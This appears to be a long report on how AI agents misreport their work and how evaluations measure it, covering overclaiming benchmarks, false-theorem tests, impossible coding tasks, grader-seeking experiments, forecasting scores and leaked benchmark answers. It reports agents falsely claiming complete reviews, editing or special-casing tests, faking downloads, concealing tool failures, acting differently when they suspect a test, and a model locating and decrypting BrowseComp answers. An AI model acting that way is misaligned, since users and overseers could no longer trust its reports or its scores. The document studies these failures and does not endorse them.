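A program then checked which files each agent had read. It counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file had appeared in the output of the agent's tools. If any file remained untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of files. It labelled the report an explicit overclaim if the agent claimed to have read everything, an omission if the agent did not mention the gap, and an admission if the agent disclosed it.

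Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%) and admitted this in 152 of them. The reports from the other 622 runs, or 80.4% of the 774, were misleading: 409 explicitly overclaimed and 213 were omissions.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted | Omitted | Overclaimed | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
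| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

Grok 4.6 left the gap out of 54 reports from its 82 incomplete runs and made explicit false statements in another 8. Counting only the false statements would have made it look by far the most honest of the twelve models. Claude Opus 5 never left out the gap, and although it overclaimed in more than half of its incomplete runs, it had the lowest overall rate of misleading reports.

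Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Incomplete reading, not the false claim itself, probably explains most of the difference, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the necessary lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were harder to spot. But admitting a gap lets the reader go back and check the rest, which a reader who believes the review was complete has no reason to do.

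### One line counts as a file

The file measure is lenient, since a 300-line file counts as touched if a search displays one unique line of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines, and the team did not count claims of full reading in those runs as overclaims. The 67.9% figure therefore underestimates how often agents' reading fell short.

The measure could be too harsh on an agent that runs a program over every file and sees only a summary. The agent would count as having touched none of the files, though its review may be adequate. The judge would then have to recognise the agent's description of its method as disclosure.

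The measure also can't show whether an agent read carefully. In a separate check, the team gave a model a single file with a faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its usual, correct form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. The record for those runs would still show that the model had read the whole file.

Using a model as the judge is less worrying here than in K-Bench, because this judge only had to compare a report with a list. When Smyth and colleagues had it judge each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim, which does not affect the 80.4% figure. However, a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time.

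The rates also reflect how the team chose its tasks. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the team made the sets larger and scattered the evidence. The results therefore apply to demanding reviews and are weak evidence of how often agents mislead people about easy ones.

A further experiment shows why the denominator matters. The team had six of the models do 600 runs without subagents and another 600 in which they had to use them. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, even though the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A user would be better off with subagents, although the agents were less likely to admit the gaps that remained. The main agent may have found those gaps harder to notice because it had not done all the reading itself.

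### Theorems that nobody can prove

The agents in OverclaimBench could have completed their whole task. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) made success impossible by turning competition problems from 2025 into 504 false theorems, which remain valid negative controls however good models become. One original problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none. A language model drafted the alterations, and a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad made them more plausible or discarded them.

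Grading is also easy, because the judge only has to check whether the model claims to have proved the theorem and doesn't have to find the mistake in the proof. Its verdicts matched human labels on 95% of the 250 replies that the team checked. GPT-5 did best of the ten models but offered proofs of 29.0% of the false theorems, compared with 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Many of these false claims may be honest errors. Among the problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version in 21.5% of cases where it could solve the original problem and 47.7% of cases where it couldn't. A model that can't find a correct argument is probably also worse at detecting flaws in its own. The scoring is lenient about one kind of omission, since a model passes if it corrects the theorem and proves the true version without telling the user that the statement it was given was false.

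*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer test of this kind, BrokenArXiv, with 87 false statements based on research papers from February to April 2026. A model passes if it recognises that a statement is false or says that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.5 claimed to prove 28.3% of the statements, GPT-5.4 62.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 95.5%. All four models now have successors. They also worked without tools, whereas a research agent could have searched for counterexamples by computer.

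The two GPT models had similar mathematical ability. On a companion test of true research questions, GPT-5.4 scored 67.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.1%. That gain seems too small to explain why false claims fell by more than half, so OpenAI may have changed how readily the model questions what a user tells it.

### Contradictory tests and missing files

Programmers check code with tests that compare its output with the expected result. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered such tests so that they contradicted the written description of what the code should do. For example, the description implies that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the test requires 3. Code that passes every test must therefore violate the description. Under the strictest instructions, the model had to stop and explain if it found a faulty test.

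Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected when it was being tested and gave the wrong answer only then, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in large software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of small, self-contained problems with one wrong expected value.

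Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on small problems with contradictory tests by making the instructions stricter. In the large projects, a command that let the model hand the task to a human reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. The same command had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

An agent can pass an ImpossibleBench task and still report honestly, for example by rewriting a test against instructions and then telling the user that it did so. A tester who wants to measure overclaiming therefore has to read the agent's final message too.

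Newer models still cheat on impossible programming tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of the company's own set of problems, or 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

A tester can also withhold something the task requires. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools or with missing or unsuitable files. When the agents could not open a file, they did not report this in 62.5% of cases on average. When the file they were supposed to download did not exist, they wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download in 45.0% of cases. The team counted a fake as honest if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic.

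Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When the team dropped this requirement, one DeepSeek model concealed 47.5% of its failures, down from 87.5%.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports lower rates from a more recent test. After a tool failed, agents made up a value or a reason for not giving one in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response made the failure explicit. Adding a sentence to the prompt to give agents a way to report a failure cut the rate to about a tenth.

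How visible a failure is may also explain why Claude Fable 5 looks honest in one test and dishonest in another. Digital Applied (2026) cites a test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, in which models summarised coding sessions with failed tests and unfinished features. Only 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5's reports on incomplete reviews were misleading 75% of the time. A failed test leaves an error message in the record, but nothing there marks a file the agent never opened, so the agent has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. Anthropic's newer models may have become better at reporting failures that are in the record than at looking for ones that aren't, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

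### Random letters among real ciphers

A tester could build a similar control for codebreaking by mixing pages of random letters with real ciphertexts. The random pages need to be long enough that no ordinary key turns them into English by accident. By the same arithmetic as for K4, a random page of 25 letters would have more than 300 simple substitution keys that produce passable English. On a random page of 200 letters, the chance that even one ten-letter Vigenère key with an unknown alphabet would do so is about 1 in 2⁵⁰⁵.

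The random pages should also resemble the real ones. Two letters picked at random from an English text match about 6.7% of the time, even after simple substitution, compared with 3.8% for random letters. An agent could therefore immediately tell random pages from pages enciphered by simple substitution. A ten-letter Vigenère key lowers the rate for a 200-letter message to about 4.1%, close enough to 3.8% that the agent would have to investigate further.

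The tester should tell the agent that some pages may contain no message. Otherwise the instructions contain a false claim, and the agent's mistake may come partly from trusting them.

| What the agent reports | If the page is random | If the page is a real cipher that the agent did not solve |
|---|---|---|
| A plaintext without a working key | Confabulation | Confabulation, perhaps around a few correct words |
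| A plaintext with a key about as long as the page | A forced solution and an overclaim | A forced solution and an overclaim |
| "This page contains no message" | True, but an overclaim if the agent tried only a few methods | False, and an overclaimed failure |
| "I found no solution" | Honest abstention | Honest abstention |
| The methods it ruled out, and a probability that the page is random | A partial-progress report that also tests calibration | The same |

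Someone still has to check the record, since an agent could list methods it never tried. But a claimed plaintext is easier to judge on a long random page than on a short real cipher, where a wrong reading may be an honest error. An agent that claims to have deciphered the random page has almost certainly invented the text, forced it or made a gross error in checking it.

Including real ciphers prevents an agent from getting a perfect result by declining everything, and lets evaluators compare its false claims on real and random pages. Suppose an agent receives 40 real ciphers and 40 random pages, solves 25 of the real ones and falsely claims to have solved 6 of the other 15. If it claims to have solved none of the random pages, it probably overclaims when a partial solution looks promising. If it also claims to have solved 16 of the random pages, it invents plaintexts even when it has no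 evidence for them.

Random pages take almost no effort to make, so the tester can use enough of them to measure low rates of false claims precisely. If an agent makes no false claims on 40 pages, its true rate could still be as high as 9% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With none on 400 pages, that upper limit falls below 1%. First Proof would need 40 batches to set 400 problems.

### Learning to please the grader

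Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. If the score depends only on the final report, an agent that admits skipping files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. The model could then learn to produce whatever scores well.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, teaching one that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and teaching the other the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Any difference in the copies' behaviour had to come from what they had been taught.

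The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that did not include safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could keep its promise, and nearly always did when it believed the grader valued honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also grew during training.

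This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants, but it does not show that this dependence causes overclaiming in the agents people use. The promise experiment used only versions of o3 without safety training, and the dishonest act was breaking a promise, not writing a false report. The agents in OverclaimBench received no information about a grader. They may also have overclaimed for reasons that don't involve trying to please anyone, such as losing track of their files, trusting a subagent, or writing the report from their plan instead of from the record.

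Smyth and colleagues suggest another explanation based on training. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always finished them, then reports of finished work were always true. A model could have learned to write "I reviewed every file" at the end of a job without learning that the statement must be true. It would then overclaim on a long job without considering what a grader wants.

OpenAI has tried to correct the incentive by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, the GPT-5.6 models came after this change, but 93.6% of the models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Nobody has published results for the same models without the training, so it may have helped, but it evidently did not carry over fully to long reviews. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern in Guo and colleagues' test. It never concealed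 that a file did not exist online, but in 62.5% of cases it concealed that it could not open a file.

Newer Claude models also show that honesty in one setting does not always carry over to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model, reports that the model falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than earlier models did. But it was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to do so and the harm seemed low.

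A tester could combine the two experiments to find out how much overclaiming comes from trying to please graders. The tester would teach one copy of a model that graders reward reports that sound complete, and another copy that graders reward reports that disclose gaps. Both copies would then do the OverclaimBench reviews. If 90% of the first copy's incomplete reviews were misleading but only 20% of the second copy's were, beliefs about the grader would matter a great deal. If both rates were near 80%, carelessness or habit would be a better explanation.

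### Agents that recognise a test

All these tasks are artificial, and models sometimes notice. Højmark and colleagues quote reasoning in which models suspected that a choice between the user's preference and the grader's was a test. One model decided to side with the user because it thought graders would reward that. The team picked these examples deliberately, so the examples show that models can reason this way but not how often they do. Digital Applied reports that in coding environments where Anthropic saw a high risk of models gaming the grader, the model showed unspoken awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes.

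This could bias the results in either direction. Smyth and colleagues argue, about OverclaimBench, that if agents behave better when they suspect a test of honesty, they mislead real users more often than they do in tests. But a false theorem looks like an exam question, and exam questions usually ask for proofs of true statements. A model that notices the resemblance might trust the question more than it would trust a colleague's new conjecture, and so make more false claims in the test than in real work.

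Petrov and colleagues have some evidence that trust in an examiner doesn't fully explain why models claim to prove false theorems. When they edited conversations so that models appeared to have proposed the theorems themselves, the models claimed to prove them even more often, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

OverclaimBench is less vulnerable to the objection than the impossible tasks. Its jobs are feasible, its prompts are neutral, and the eight proprietary models ran in the software that their makers sell. Yang and colleagues also found unfaithful reports from agents working for real developers, which shows that testers did not create the problem. The exact percentages from the tests may still not apply elsewhere.

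Testers could measure how recognizing a test affects an agent's behavior by giving it the same review in two versions, one with an obvious clue such as a folder named "evaluation". If the agent misled at the same rate in both, recognition would probably matter little for this task. Reading the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion is less reliable. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, so the absence of any mention of a test is weak evidence that a model didn't notice one.

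## Forecasting tournaments: answers that nobody has yet

Testers have to hide the answer from the agent when they plant a defect, but not when they ask about the future, because nobody has the answer yet. Forecasting tournaments have used questions about the future for decades, first to test human experts and now to test AI, and their organisers have learned how to score forecasters who are honestly unsure.

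### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Because they used phrases like "a real possibility", they could all say afterwards that they had been right. Tetlock therefore asked 284 experts for numerical probabilities, collecting tens of thousands over about two decades. He found that on average the experts did little if any better than simple rules such as projecting the recent trend.

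In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament with several hundred questions about world affairs. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers and grouped the most accurate 2% or so as "superforecasters". AI developers now compare their systems with superforecasters.

A tournament question has to be precise enough that nobody can argue about the answer later. For example, the forecasting website Metaculus asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026 and took the answer, $4.103 a gallon, from the government's energy statistics. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026, each participant enters a probability before a deadline. Even professional question writers are sometimes not precise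 enough. In the spring 2026 tournament that Wilson (2026) analyses in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Metaculus had to annul 30 of 327 questions.

### Bots against professionals

That tournament had 173 bots, which are AI systems that forecast without human help. They answered the 297 remaining questions, and ten professional human forecasters, the Pros, answered 99 of the same ones. The Pros had three days for each question, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It then combined the ten best bots into a team, choosing them by their results on the other questions. When the answer to a question is yes, the bot team's score is

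100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability).

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season with a Pro team. The last column below converts each average into the probability that the bots typically gave the actual outcome, as a percentage of the probability the Pros gave it.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability relative to the Pros' |
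|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the Pros were better (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have been better by several points. But four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

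The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which takes some questions from prediction websites and generates others from databases. In 2024, human experts clearly beat the best language model on 200 of its questions. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test of whether the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was less accurate than superforecasters gave p = 0.41.

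The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, however, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But the institute also says that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster says that if enough systems enter, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Chance is a poor explanation for the 17 entries that ranked above the superforecasters on database questions in July, though many of those entries probably rely on similar models and so aren't independent results.

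Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe another problem with questions from prediction websites in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A bot can look up the human traders' probability and repeat it, which would match human performance without any forecasting skill.

The Metaculus results are better evidence on both counts, because the Pros forecast privately and at the same time as the bots. In 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. It is still unclear whether they do as well on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

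### A penalty that rewards honest doubt

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − y)².

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an agent believes that its proof has a probability q of being right, but reports p. With probability q its penalty is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p². The expected penalty is therefore

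q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so it expects to do best by reporting what it believes. If it believes 70%, it expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. The squaring is essential because if the penalty were just the gap between p and y, the same agent would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, giving it a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

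The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is also zero only at p = q.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. If an agent's proof is wrong, raising the agent's stated confidence in it from 99% to 99.99% barely changes the Brier penalty, from 0.980 to 0.9998, but doubles the logarithmic one, from −4.6 to −9.2. A wrong claim of 100% has a logarithmic score of minus infinity. The heavier penalty suits mathematics, where authors routinely present proofs as certain, but it also means one mistake can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts.

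Either rule rewards honesty only if the agent wants a good average score rather than a high rank. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who had set out to "maximize my probability of winning". Suppose 20 questions all depend on one election that is a coin toss. A forecaster who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who picks a winner and answers every question with 0% or 100% averages 0.5 in the long run, but half the time gets a perfect score and tops the leaderboard. An agent whose ten proofs all use one doubtful lemma could gamble the same way.

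### Ten decipherments

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, put forecasts with the same stated probability into a group. Let N be the number of forecasts and o the share of all of them that came true. For group k, let nₖ be its size, fₖ the stated probability and oₖ the share that came true. Then

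calibration error = Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² ÷ N,

resolution = Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² ÷ N,

uncertainty = o(1 − o).

Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

Suppose three agents each state how likely ten decipherments are to be right. Four of the five that look strong prove right, as do two of the five that look weak. The first agent says 80% for the strong cases and 40% for the weak ones. The second is overconfident and says 99% and 90%. The third, included for comparison, says 60% every time.

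| | Calibrated | Overconfident | Always 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.143 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.343 | 0.240 |
| Average logarithmic score | −0.59 | −1.18 | −0.67 |

The overconfident agent scores worse than one that always forecasts 50%, but it has the same resolution as the calibrated agent, so its forecasts contain the same information. A reader who knew its record could take its "99%" to mean 80% and its "90%" to mean 40%. Nobody can correct the third agent this way, because it is already perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a reader decide which decipherment to trust.

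Paleka and colleagues make the same point with an election for pope among 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, but has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and is much more useful.

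Ten forecasts are too few to establish calibration. A calibrated agent that says 80% five times will get exactly four right only 41% of the time. Measuring a true rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 forecasts at that level. Severe overconfidence can be detected with far fewer forecasts. A calibrated agent that says 99% ten times has only about a 0.4% chance of being wrong two or more times, provided the cases are independent.

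A small lead can depend on very few questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster with a moderate amount of random error would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters scored 0.086 on 16 races and the betting site Polymarket scored 0.101, where lower is better. Those scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where officials were still counting. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where superforecasters gave the eventual winner 52% and Polymarket gave him 43%. Iowa accounts for about two fifths of the gap.

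EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. An AI agent could likewise be well calibrated overall but overconfident about proofs.

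### Odds on a proof

A tester can score research in the same way whenever someone already has the answer or will soon judge the result. Before anyone checks the result, the agent states the probability that it is right. The tester has to define "right" as carefully as Metaculus defines its questions, for instance as a plaintext that matches at least 95% of the letters in the known solution, or a proof in which two of three named referees find no major error.

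The agent can also update its probability as it works. Suppose it finds a table of substitutions for an enciphered letter and gives it a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. It then tests the table on a crib it had set aside. The right table would fit the crib 95% of the time, and a wrong one, after so many attempts, perhaps 5% of the time. The table fits, which multiplies the odds by 19, to 19 to 9, a probability of 68%. Then the fifth line comes out as gibberish. The right table would produce such a line 10% of the time, because of a copying error or a change of key, and a wrong one 60% of the time. This divides the odds by six and lowers the probability to 26%.

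If the agent now reports that it has deciphered the letter, the tester can see from the log that this is an overclaim, without opening the answer. The tester can also use the log to check the agent's forecasts if it repeatedly estimates the same thing, such as its chance of having the right answer by the deadline. Suppose its estimates for 100 problems average 30% halfway through and 60% at the end. At most one of these averages can match the share of problems it gets right, so the agent was too pessimistic earlier, too optimistic later, or both.

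When an agent simply claims success, its confidence could be anywhere from a good guess to near-certainty. If it gives a probability for each proof, a mathematician with time to read three can start with the ones at 95% and leave those at 55%. Readers can also choose their own threshold for taking a result seriously, whereas under First Proof's abstention rule the agent decides what they see. However, readers can't tell from one number where a proof is weak. An agent could give a probability for each lemma, which would make its partial-progress report much easier to use.

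### Good odds, invented reasons

Scoring rules apply only to the number a forecaster submits. In its standard prompt, Metaculus asks its own bots to write out how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about, but this reasoning isn't scored.

An agent can therefore be well calibrated and still invent its explanations. Suppose it has learned that decipherments as fluent as its current one are right about 70% of the time. It reports 70%, then writes that it tested the key on a second letter, which it never did. If it does this 100 times and is right 70 times, its calibration is perfect and all 100 explanations are false. Someone has to compare each explanation with the log to discover this.

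The mismatch need not involve dishonesty. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model data from simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from the orbits but produced a different faulty law of gravity for each system. A model can learn useful patterns without finding the reason for them, so a tester who wants to know whether an agent's theory is right has to ask about it separately.

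### Testing on the past

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often use *back-testing*. They choose a past date, ask the model about events after it, and score the forecasts immediately. But the answers are already known, and Paleka and colleagues describe how knowledge from after the chosen date gets into the forecasts.

The way questions are chosen can reveal their answers. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. If that question appears in a back-test run in 2025, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the tester could not yet have confirmed a yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another gave away their answers like this. Researchers also write questions afterwards from news reports, such as whether a body would be found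 in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. These questions can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened.

Date-limited search results can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and allowed only pages from before October 2024, one result was dated January 2024 but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

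Training data is harder to inspect. GPT-4o's stated knowledge cutoff was October 2023, and it normally responded that it had no information about later events. When the team told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. The date could have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a November meeting, so the answer only suggests that the training data included events after October.

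Such leaks affect honesty as well as scores. A model that partly remembers an outcome may attribute its confident forecast to base rates and expert opinion. That explanation would be false, perhaps with no sign of it in the log. Testers can reduce the risk by using only events from after the model's release, and only questions whose answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test, whatever it turned out to be. Live tournaments such as ForecastBench avoid these leaks altogether.

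### Models that stop in 1913

A more thorough remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a Polish model trained this way, lists a series of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022 and other models with cutoffs as early as 1913. Training a modern model further on old books is no substitute, because the model retains knowledge of later events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, does not count modern models adapted in this way as having a cutoff.

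Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes from the scanned books. They then had to teach the model to answer questions. Because example answers written by a modern model would have brought in modern knowledge, they allowed only answers built from the words of an old source text, plus common words such as "the".

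Some information from after the cutoff still got into the training data. When the team asked about historical events, one version of TypewriterLM gave correct information about 20.3% of events up to its cutoff and 0.6% of later ones. It had information about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both to journals that began before 1913. The library's catalogue dated every volume by the year the series started, so later volumes were included.

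The 0.6% is low partly because the model recalls only 20.3% of the events it was permitted to learn. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, roughly 3% of the later events must have been in its training text (0.6 ÷ 20.3). A more capable model trained on the same text would recall more of them. Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, could name the US president of 1936.

### Einstein's problem of 1911

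The most ambitious test of this kind comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has proposed training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

Early attempts have mostly failed. 张 reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla gave a model trained on text from before 1900 a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it usually imitated the language of old physics books without following the physics.

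Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models cannot invent a new explanation from very little data, as general relativity required. Hla's result only weakly supports this, because models trained only on old text are poor at much easier tasks. TypewriterLM answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while a smaller modern model answered 77%. Newer results in mathematics also complicate the argument. According to 张, Mullainathan considers the AI refutation of an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May 2026 a real conceptual advance, though it combined ideas already in the literature.

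A success would also need careful checking, because everyone who might run the test knows the answer. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which was an important step towards general relativity. Choosing that puzzle out of all the physics of the period is a large hint, much as the choice of questions can reveal the answers in a back-test. A tester could weaken the hint by adding puzzles that led to no new theory. In 1905, for example, Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict special relativity, but later experiments did not confirm them. A model that announced a revolutionary theory for every puzzle, including that one, would be overclaiming even if one of its theories resembled Einstein's.

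The tester could also ask for a number and a probability. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds. General relativity gives about 1.75, and astronomers who measured the effect during the 1919 eclipse favoured the larger value. If the model gave 1.75 and showed its calculation, the tester would have much better evidence than a few sentences that sound like Einstein. If it gave 0.83 with 60% confidence and identified a step that might be wrong, it would have failed the test but written an honest report.

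## Tests whose answers leaked

When a test uses a planted defect, a solved cipher or an unpublished proof, somebody already has the answer, and it may leak to the agent. The tester's count of false claims may then be wrong, and the agent may describe work it never did. Back-tests on past events carry the same risk, but a question about next month's election doesn't, because it has no answer yet.

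### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

BrowseComp, a test from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. OpenAI published the questions and answers in encrypted form, which keeps them from turning up in an agent's searches. In early 2026 Anthropic ran the test on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model had, in the company's words, "recognized the test, then found and decrypted answers to it". A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, quotes this statement and describes one run. The model used about 30 million tokens on ordinary research, began to suspect that it was being tested, worked out which test the question came from, and searched for the answers.

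Anthropic uses an automated pipeline to search the transcripts of its test runs for cheating. After improving the pipeline, it corrected its scores for Opus 4.6 on 6 March 2026 and also corrected those for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had run each model as a single agent and as a team in which one agent delegates to others.

| Model and setup | Cases flagged | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
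|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, team | 11 | Blocked the leaks and re-ran them; 8 were still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, team | 11 | Blocked the leaks and re-ran them; 5 were still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

The single-agent figures count only cases that the earlier pipeline had missed. All the figures cover every kind of unintended solution, and Anthropic's system card doesn't list the encrypted answers separately. The Opus team's 11 cases are still less than 1% of the questions. Re-running them lowered the score by 0.24 points, while marking them wrong would have lowered it by 0.87. Re-running was fairer, though it gave the agents a second try.

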